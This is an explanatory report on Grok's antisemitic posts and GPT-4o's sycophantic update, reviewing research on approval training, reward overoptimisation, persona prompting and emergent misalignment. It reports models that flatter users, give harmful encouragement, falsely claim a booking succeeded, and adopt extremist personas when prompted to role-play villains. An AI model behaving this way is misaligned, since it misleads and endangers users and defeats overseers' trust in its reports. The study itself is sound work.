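An engineer who tests only the retrained model will see hateful replies fall from 200 to 4 when the restored lines are removed, and will blame the lines. If another engineer keeps the lines and compares the two models, the count rises from 5 to 200 with the retrained one, so the retraining seems to be the cause. Both comparisons are sound, because the outburst needed both the lines and the retraining. If xAI hadn't retrained Grok in a way that mattered, the two rows would look alike. Outsiders can't tell which table is closer to the truth without also running the restored lines on an earlier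 version of the model.

The evidence for retraining so far consists of a stated plan, suggestive timing and expert opinion. Retraining would help explain the weekend's antisemitic replies, which the code update can't, but so would a change in Grok's sources. Walls gave thezvi's readers a possible example: a larger prompt change two days before the worst posts had removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and search results. If both dates are right, that change probably came too late to explain the Hollywood reply, but it might have made the following days worse. Harwell and Tiku concluded that a company has so many ways to shape a chatbot that outsiders struggle to identify the cause of its behaviour.

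### Who wrote the lines, and why the model obeyed

xAI hasn't said who wrote the deprecated instructions, when, or for what purpose. The resemblance between one of them and the published prompt gives a clue. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the version from about two months earlier warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, and the restored set contained nearly the same warning. The old lines therefore look like a relative of @grok's normal instructions and not like sabotage by an outsider. Since Willison couldn't find the line about offending people in the published history, it probably dates from before xAI began publishing, or from a version that it never published.

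The style was also close to what Musk had wanted from the start. When Grok launched, he described it as "based" and fond of sarcasm, and joked that he had no idea who could have guided it that way. This suggests that whoever wrote the lines was trying to build the chatbot Musk had advertised, though it doesn't show that he wrote them or knew they were still in the code. The update may have restored the lines by accident on 7 July, but writing them in the first place was a company choice.

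The age of the instructions complicates xAI's explanation. Programmers normally deprecate code that has been in use. If @grok once ran on these instructions without praising Hitler, they can't be the whole cause, and something else must have changed by July. It could have been the model, the rest of the prompt, or the posts and sources Grok was reading. But the instructions may never have been live together, or Grok may have said similar things earlier, when fewer people were watching. xAI could largely settle the matter by saying when the instructions were last in use and how Grok behaved then.

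xAI did describe the tests that normally come before a release. It said that it evaluates each new model on its own, connects it to @grok, and then tests the whole system again, including against the kinds of people who use X. That procedure seems well suited to catching a chatbot that copies trolls. But xAI described it mainly as a check on new models, and didn't say whether the update to the surrounding code had gone through it. Afterwards the company said that it had added more monitoring and more checks before release. An industry expert who spoke anonymously to Harwell and Tiku accused xAI of "violating all the norms that actually exist" on safety. Days after the incident, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish, and hadn't given details of the internal evaluations it claimed to have run.

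Grok's own part in the failure is the hardest to assess. A new employee told by a manager to match customers' tone and keep things lively would not take this as permission to praise genocide when a neo-Nazi walked in, because they would know the manager had ordinary customers in mind. Grok also had a conflicting instruction, in the restored set, to stick to "truth-seeking and neutrality". The whole prompt could be read sensibly, but on 8 July Grok repeatedly failed to act on that reading.

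This may have been shallow judgement, with Grok following the nearest instruction without considering its purpose. It may also have been weak training, if xAI never taught Grok firmly enough that some requests are out of bounds whatever the prompt says. xAI said the restored lines had made Grok ignore its core values, and so conceded that a few sentences about tone could override them. thezvi was very confident that the weekend's "politically incorrect" line wouldn't have had anything like this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If the same is true of the three restored lines, the fault was partly in the model xAI had trained, even if the code update exposed it.

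## Experiments on training models with user approval

OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of its April update partly to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it published no measurements to support this. The best check on its explanation comes from experiments on other models, in which researchers could vary the reward and observe the effect. These experiments are much more relevant to ChatGPT than to Grok, because xAI didn't blame user ratings for Grok's posts.

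### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 labelled the pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the crowdworkers' choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, so training a model on these choices could reward both truthfulness and agreement with the user.

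Users are often right, so a preference for answers that agree with them is hard to interpret. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a model grade how far each answer in three public datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. The margin in the last column is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

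| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer won | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer won | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

These margins are small, and many of the positive ones come from cases where the user was right. But visitors were less discerning on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, where a candidate version of GPT-4o had done unexpectedly well before its launch. The margin there rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an unsound moral or interpersonal claim. In Community Alignment, the margin for such claims was −2.3, so annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. The Chatbot Arena margin was also about twice as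 large for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones. The two answers compared on that site usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may sometimes have won for other reasons.

People asking about their own lives have more reason to enjoy agreement than visitors comparing chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one on advice about conflicts with other people. Participants rated the sycophantic model's answers more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. This may be partly because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often.

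Version HH, the candidate that OpenAI released in April, reportedly did well in its trial because users preferred its answers and came back more often. A company that judged Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic model by the same measures would have counted it as an improvement and missed any effect on whether people apologized. The study's participants only reported what they intended to do, though, which is weaker evidence than OpenAI's counts of actual visits.

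### What a reward model learns from these choices

Companies can't ask a person to judge every answer a model writes during training, so they usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward.

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with it above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the false answer more often as the misconceptions became harder. None of them was the user who had stated the misconception, so vanity can't explain their choices, and some must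 have found the false answer convincing.

A reward model with this weakness doesn't always make a chatbot more sycophantic. The researchers had a model generate up to 32 answers to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the best, a method called best-of-N sampling. Choosing from more answers made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the poem mistakes became more common, and so did favourable feedback on arguments that the user liked.

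Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on human feedback should increase sycophancy and when it should reduce it. In the simplest case, a user has said something false and the model can either agree or correct them. If the agreeing answer's reward is higher by *g*, and *s* is the strength with which training pursues the reward, then

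odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(s × g)

Suppose the model agrees 20% of the time before training and *g* is 0.5. With *s* at 2, it will agree about 40% of the time, and with *s* at 4, about 65%. If the correction has the higher reward by the same amount, the same two strengths reduce agreement to about 8% and 3%. A model that agreed only 0.1% of the time before training will reach just 0.7% with the stronger training. So a small bias in the reward can have a large effect, but mainly on questions where the model already gave both answers fairly often.

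Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took a set of factual questions in which the user had suggested something false, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Best-of-N sampling then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

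### More training on the same reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of answers changes as they are optimised for an imperfect reward. Human judging would have required an enormous number of ratings, so the researchers used one reward model, which they called the "gold standard", in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its judgements and then optimised answers to score well on these models. The gold-standard score rose at first, then fell with too much optimisation.

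For reinforcement learning, the curve has a simple formula:

Q(d) = d(a − b log d)

*Q* is the gain in true quality, and *d* measures how far training has moved the model's answers from where they started (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The constants *a* and *b* depend on factors such as the size of the reward model and of its training data. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the gain is 2 at a distance of 1, peaks at about 2.7 when the distance is also about 2.7, and falls to zero at a distance of about 7.4. Under this formula, the gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, whatever the constants.

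*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. A company therefore can't avoid the problem by dropping the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect. This means a company can't easily calculate where the peak lies, and OpenAI couldn't look up how much training on thumbs ratings would be too much.

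Gao and colleagues measured general quality, and their judge was a model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured sycophancy directly, in an experiment that trained a model on written grading criteria instead of human choices. They selected 20 worthy-sounding values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write criteria for each. The request didn't mention sycophancy, yet the criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge applying the criteria. For comparison, they trained other copies on criteria that favoured the opposite of each value.

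After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for the comparison models. The gap grew with training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500, as one would expect if the reward was the cause. For supportiveness, the gap reached 6 points. But these values were chosen to produce the effect, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The effect of a reward that mildly favours agreement can evidently stay mild even after a good deal of training.

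### Training on simulated thumbs

The experiment closest to what OpenAI did produced much more extreme behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings and repeated the cycle with new conversations until the ratings stopped improving. They adapted a training method called KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

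| Situation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user confides a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of an error | To say that it had booked the ticket, or to put the user off the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | A user who went ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
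| A user asks a loaded political question | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The original model did almost none of this, apart from giving some bad advice in the third situation. The changes appeared within a few rounds of training. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

In these first runs, all the simulated users rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy-like conversations, this time with only 2% of users approving of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background details, and gave harmful encouragement only to them and sensible advice to everyone else. It could do this even when the background didn't describe the user as gullible. Such a change would barely affect an average over all users.

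Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason in private before it answered. This should have helped if its failures came from haste, but the model almost never reasoned its way out of the harmful advice, and usually argued that the advice was good for the user. The researchers warn that this written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Even so, the behaviour persisted, as one would expect if it came from a bad reward and not from shallow judgement.

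The researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users approved of bad answers, so the results show how a model responds to such ratings, but not how often real people give them. The model also learned mainly from user ratings, whereas OpenAI combined its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data with other signals.

### Sycophancy without approval training

A serious objection to blaming approval is that models can be sycophantic before anyone has rewarded them for it. This objection goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), which used language models to write test questions. In each one, a user gives a short biography that reveals an opinion, then asks about politics, philosophy or research on language models. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026), the 2022 paper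 found that large base models already tended to agree with the user, and that training on human feedback neither added to this tendency nor removed it. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the questions about language model research on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy, but did find it in later models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the objection on three families of small models whose developers have published a copy from every stage of training. They measured how often each copy dropped a correct answer under pressure, sided with the user's opinion, or flattered the user when giving personal advice. Some of their results, in percentages, were:

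| Behaviour and model | Base model | After training on example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in advice, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| Siding with opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Siding with opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Dropping correct answers, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Dropping correct answers, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |

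In all nine combinations of test and model, the model's sycophancy score after training only on example answers was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's largest increase in siding with users' opinions came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of example answers matters more than users' preferences.

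Yao and colleagues studied 13 versions of models from five lines of development and found that part of the disagreement comes from failing to separate two behaviours, following a user's hint and giving way when a user objects. In a typical test, they put a hint such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. Every base model moved towards the suggested answer, and moved further when the hint came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when the model had already answered and the user merely objected, the base models mostly kept their answers, while every later version that could be tested against its base gave way more often. Versions trained only on example answers already gave way more often than their bases. Further preference training made one line of models give way more and another less.

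There is strong evidence that approval isn't the only source of sycophancy, which should lower confidence in any account that blames thumbs ratings for all of GPT-4o's flattery. This evidence is less of a problem for OpenAI's explanation of the April update, because OpenAI only had to explain why the model changed. GPT-4o had finished its base training and its initial training on example answers long before, so any sycophancy it picked up there was already present in March. The update did include fresher data, which could have increased sycophancy without involving approval, but OpenAI hasn't said what those data were.

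Approval also had less opportunity to do damage in the open models than in ChatGPT. Their developers used fixed public datasets for preference training, with between 7 and 43 times fewer examples than the models saw when learning from example answers. ChatGPT's users were comparing answers millions of times a day. Even in the public datasets, the preferred answers were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure that Yang and colleagues took from the models' internal activity. This pushed the models towards sycophancy, even where the effect was too weak to show up in their behaviour.

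Finally, approval may also have influenced the example answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other companies' leading models wrote a sizeable part of them, and those models had been through preference training themselves. A small model that imitates a flattering one could learn to flatter without receiving any ratings.

### What carries over to GPT-4o

By April 2025, OpenAI could have read the 2022 studies by Perez and by Gao, Sharma's from 2023, and two from 2024: the June study of methods without a separate reward model, and Williams's from November. It would have had little trouble finding them, since Gao's co-author John Schulman worked at OpenAI, and Sharma and colleagues had tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 resisted wrong suggestions better than the other four models they tested, which may have reassured OpenAI. Williams and colleagues had warned about thumbs ratings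 in particular, five months before the update. The studies by Cheng, Shapira, Yao, Yang and Bhattacharjee all appeared after the update, so they can help explain the failure but can't show that OpenAI ignored them.

Thumbs ratings are probably riskier than the crowdworkers' choices in most of these datasets. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward will favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, since people are likely to approve of an answer that repeats their own misconception. ChatGPT's users rated answers to their own prompts. Users also reveal a lot about themselves in their prompts, whereas a model normally has no information about the crowdworker who will rate its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to them.

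OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's memory could have made this worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question. Without any retraining, the profiles increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 points on average and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o. The profiles were synthetic and always relevant, so a real memory full of irrelevant facts might have less effect.

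It is harder to explain why GPT-4o praised almost everybody, including people who were joking, when the model in Williams's most realistic experiment flattered selectively. Perhaps most real users reward some flattery, as Cheng and colleagues' results suggest, so a model has little reason to be selective. Or OpenAI's training may have been too brief or too diluted to teach GPT-4o which users wanted praise.

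These experiments don't show how much the thumbs signal contributed. Ratings that strongly favoured bad answers transformed Williams's model in a few rounds, while criteria that leaned towards agreement shifted Bhattacharjee's model by about 3 points in 1,000 steps. Where GPT-4o fell between them depends on the signal's unpublished weight and how long OpenAI trained on it.

### Remedies in the reward and the data

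The most direct remedy is to lower the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the two-answer example above, it is 0.5, which equals the agreeing answer's lead in reward, and the model would keep agreeing 20% of the time. They didn't test this penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

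This calculation keeps a model about as sycophantic as it was before the training. Applied to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which Altman already considered too sycophantic, it would have prevented the April deterioration but left the existing flattery in place. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and a model trained to score well may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

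A better judge would help too. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model less sycophantic just by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring, but the improvement fell well short of what a perfect judge could achieve. In a test on the hardest misconceptions, they drew 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. The ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic answer for about 75% of the misconceptions, compared with about 25% for a judge that always chose a truthful answer when there was one. Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't guarantee less sycophancy either, as the criteria for supportiveness showed.

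Other proposals concern the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference datasets for the kinds of claims where people reward undeserved agreement, and rebalancing the datasets before training. Yang and colleagues would start earlier, with the example answers. Neither group has tested its proposal by training a model.

Williams and colleagues tested their remedies, with discouraging results. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the model had behaved badly from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped claiming false successes and instead talked users out of their trips, which is harder to notice.

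Those results also cast doubt on OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy before each release. On Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, the models trained on simulated thumbs ratings often scored no worse than before, and the added safety examples improved their scores without improving their behaviour in the therapy-like conversations. Williams and colleagues recommend using purpose-built tests and closely inspecting suspicious answers to prompts like those used in training. Outsiders can't do that inspection because only the company has the training prompts.

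## Experiments on prompts, training and extremist personas

xAI blamed three lines of instructions for Grok's posts and said the cause was independent of the underlying model. If that's right, a few sentences about tone can turn a well-behaved assistant into an extremist. Many observers doubted this and thought that xAI must have retrained Grok first. Researchers have tested what instructions and training can each do to a chatbot's character, though mostly on models other than Grok.

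### How the published prompts changed Grok's politics

The New York Times came closest to a public experiment on Grok itself. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, which lets programmers supply their own system prompt, and recreated earlier versions of @grok with the prompts xAI had published at different dates. The analysis covered thousands of responses, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025), so the reporters presumably asked each question many times.

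One question was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the 16 May prompt. Under the 6 July prompt, which allowed politically incorrect claims, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents".

By the 11 July version, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, FlowingData reports. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to the right about one time in six, so the count is weak evidence that Grok became more conservative overall. The division by subject is more informative, because random changes wouldn't separate economic questions from social ones.

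Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that an update immediately after the Hitler posts shifted Grok's answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. xAI had just deleted the "politically incorrect" line, which probably explains the shift. If so, the line did influence Grok's answers, although xAI left it out of its list of causes. The return to the right is harder to attribute. In the prompt of 11 July, xAI told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and on 12 or 15 July, depending on the source, it again permitted Grok to be politically incorrect.

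The reporters also tested what they called "Unprompted Grok", a product for businesses that runs without xAI's instructions for X. The Decoder describes this version's answers as much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. This suggests @grok's political slant came mainly from its instructions, and it counts against the theory that xAI had already trained Grok to be a right-wing partisan.

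The Times's tests showed that prompts could make Grok more conservative on some subjects, but not that they could make it express Nazi views, so the tests are much weaker evidence about the posts of 8 July. The reporters used the published prompts, which didn't contain the three restored lines, and they asked survey questions instead of continuing hateful threads. None of these accounts mentions a version that praised Hitler, even with the prompt from the weekend before the incident. The API may also have served a different model from the one answering on X that day.

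### Instructions that ask for an extremist

Instructions can have a much larger effect when they openly ask a model to play a villain. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. These models' developers have published their weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can study them. The tests used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt that told the model to play a character likely to answer it, such as an eco-extremist who promotes violence.

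When given a character to play, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions without one. Another model graded the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

All three models had already been through post-training and weren't retrained for this test, so a system prompt alone can be enough to turn an assistant into an extremist. But xAI's three lines were about bluntness, tone and engagement. They didn't describe an extremist, so any extremist character had to come from somewhere else.

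CNN's Hadas Gold tried a similar approach on commercial chatbots. According to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment*, she paid for the upgraded versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which by then was Grok 4, and tried to get them to make antisemitic remarks. With some effort, she got Grok to adopt the voice of a white nationalist. A user could therefore still get Grok to talk this way after the July incident, but one reporter's attempts can't show how often it would happen. The weakness isn't unique to Grok. The Week's *Grok brings to light wider AI antisemitism* notes that Google and OpenAI have had problems of their own, and that researchers keep finding loopholes in chatbots' safeguards.

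A user who sympathises with extremist views but doesn't ask for an extremist voice may get a very different response. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), one simulated user complained that history judges the Nazis too harshly. Grok, GPT and Claude all condemned Nazism as strongly as the audit's scale allowed in every turn of the conversation. The audit tested later models, so it doesn't show how the Grok of July 2025 would have answered.

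A chatbot can copy a user's tone without copying their opinions. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of public exchanges with @grok, includes one in which a user swore at the account while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok swore back but correctly explained that heat was acting on the proteins in the muscle. In another, a user asked for a message of sympathy to flood victims in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curses added, and Grok wrote one. Both replies are crude, but neither contains a hateful opinion. An instruction to match the tone of a post therefore doesn't by itself explain why Grok agreed with neo-Nazis. But the instruction that xAI blamed also told Grok to reflect a post's context.

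### The test that nobody seems to have published

xAI made the three lines public in July 2025, so anyone could have tested them on another chatbot with an antisemitic thread. Nobody appears to have published such a replication on Grok or any other model.

In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) asked Grok 4 the same general questions under its real system prompt and under a version they had changed to give it a conservative Christian worldview.

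To compare the two sets of answers, they used an existing statistical method. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages each set, and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers between the sets many times. If the original sets are less alike than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the prompt has probably changed. On Grok 4, the method was right in all 50 comparisons, 37 where the prompt had changed and 13 where it hadn't.

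An outsider who had run this test on @grok every day might have noticed the change of 7 July within hours. The test wouldn't have shown whether the change was dangerous, though, because even a typing error in the prompt can trigger it. It also can't reveal the wording of a hidden instruction. Kröger and Barkett had to leave out the prompt behind an earlier Grok scandal because nobody had made it public.

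A proper replication would give several models the same hateful and ordinary threads, with and without the three lines, and repeat each combination many times, which would cost little. Until someone does this, the case against the three lines depends on xAI's unpublished experiments.

### How an assistant drifts out of character

Lu and colleagues measured how often villainous prompts worked and also looked at what changes inside a model when it plays a part. They had each model play up to 275 characters, including a gamer, an oracle and a ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads and writes. They averaged the activations for each character and looked for the largest differences between the averages.

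The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled an ordinary AI assistant. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The researchers call this direction the Assistant Axis. The main directions were nearly the same in Gemma's base model, so post-training hadn't created the range of characters. The researchers think post-training moves the model to one region of that range but "only loosely tethers" it there.

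When Lu and colleagues pushed the models away from the assistant persona, the models became more likely to adopt other identities. Qwen, for instance, generated a claim that it was born in São Paulo. Models that had moved further from the assistant persona were also more likely to give harmful answers in the next turn, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The choice of character still mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

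This suggests how mild instructions could have contributed to the Grok incident. One of the restored instructions was to answer as a person would, which may have moved Grok away from its usual assistant character. An antisemitic thread could then have determined which persona it adopted. This would explain why instructions that never mention Jews had such different effects in different threads, but it is conjecture, because nobody outside xAI has been able to measure Grok's activations.

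The study also offers a good explanation for why Grok apologised and then resumed its insults. A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, which accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation, and much less on the model's previous position. If Grok worked the same way, it would apologise when replying to a critic and become abusive again when replying to the next troll.

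Models can drift from their assistant persona without hostile instructions. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and found that models stayed close to this persona when asked for help with code or writing, but drifted from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or the conversation was about the model's own nature. In one conversation, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Something similar may have happened in ChatGPT's long exchanges with people in crisis.

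The researchers also found a way to keep a model in character. While the model is writing, they adjust its activations *h* by the rule

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose that *v* has a length of 1 and τ is 5. The rule moves a model at position 3 up to 5 but leaves a model at position 6 where it is. In Qwen and Llama, the rule reduced harmful answers to the villainous prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability.

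xAI couldn't have used this published method in July 2025, because the paper appeared the next year. But the result does undermine the idea that a bad prompt is the whole explanation for a bad answer. With the same prompts, a model that was better anchored in its character gave fewer than half as many harmful answers.

A character trait can correspond to a direction in a model's activations, and post-training can also push the model along that direction, often in ways its developers didn't expect. That is how Lu and colleagues, who used similar methods, summarise a 2025 paper on "persona vectors" by Chen and colleagues. If xAI had trained Grok to be less politically correct, it could have used such directions to check whether the training had also made Grok crueller.

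### Narrow training and broad harm

There is good evidence that training on one kind of bad behaviour can produce many others. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security holes. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Goedecke and Cooper cited this effect, called emergent misalignment, to explain Grok's behaviour.

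Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

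Reinforcement learning could cause the same problem. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers or insecure code, it became malicious in other areas too. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Of about 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, the one that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment responded mainly to the speech of morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. One of the passages that activated it most was a conversation in which German airmen of the Second World War joked about their attacks. Strengthening the feature made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the badly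 trained models behave better.

The researchers' explanation is that a base model learns to imitate many characters, including villains. A villain would give bad advice, so training the model on bad advice makes it more likely to act like a villain, also when it answers questions about money or politics.

The same feature also responded strongly to prompts in which users try to get round a model's safeguards by asking it to play a character, so training and prompting may push a model in the same direction. Several of the other features that Wang and colleagues found related to sarcasm, which may be relevant to Grok because Musk advertised it as sarcastic. But these are features of GPT-4o, and Grok's may be arranged differently.

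Bad training also weakens the assistant's ordinary character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, found that the feature that weakened most was linked to the role of a helpful assistant. Strengthening it again brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the badly trained models. Weakening protective features of this kind in a model without the bad training often did little harm. In both this study and Lu and colleagues' comparison of the angel and the demon, a model could lose some of its usual character without becoming a villain.

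A model can move toward misalignment before its answers show it. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. Visible misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic feature became noticeably more active with 5% bad examples.

That makes it more plausible that Grok's "MechaHitler" posts required both retraining and the restored lines, though none of these studies tested whether mild instructions affect a slightly damaged model more than an undamaged one.

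Emergent misalignment doesn't fit everything Grok did. It affects answers on many subjects, but by all reports the private Grok chat behaved normally, and even @grok opposed genocide when a Jewish user asked about it. A defender of the explanation could reply that the damage may have been slight, or that @grok was running a different model from the private chat. The training data in these experiments was also very different from anything xAI might have used. Wang and colleagues trained models on wrong advice and bad code, not on political opinions. Cooper's claim that "anti-woke" training would awaken everything antisocial in a model is therefore an extrapolation from their results and Betley's.

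*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Afonin and colleagues in which a few narrow examples in a prompt made a model broadly misaligned without further training. A thread full of antisemitic posts could in principle affect a chatbot in a similar way. The finding gives some support to xAI's account, which blamed Grok's posts on instructions that made it imitate the thread.

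### Could posts from X have caused it?

Musk's critics had a more specific theory, that xAI had trained Grok on too many hateful posts. Musk's request for "divisive facts" had drawn some hateful posts. Vetter and colleagues' own experiments bear on this theory because they tested whether text written by people can produce emergent misalignment.

The researchers first trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of a set of open-ended questions. Next, the researchers found the features responsible and searched a million web pages for the text that activated them most. Much of it came from blogs, political opinion pieces and fan pages about fictional villains.

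They then trained models on that text. The results below are for Gemma 3 27B. An answer counts as misaligned only if it is also reasonably coherent.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good medical advice | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Subtly harmful medical advice, written by a model | 35.0% | 5.4% |
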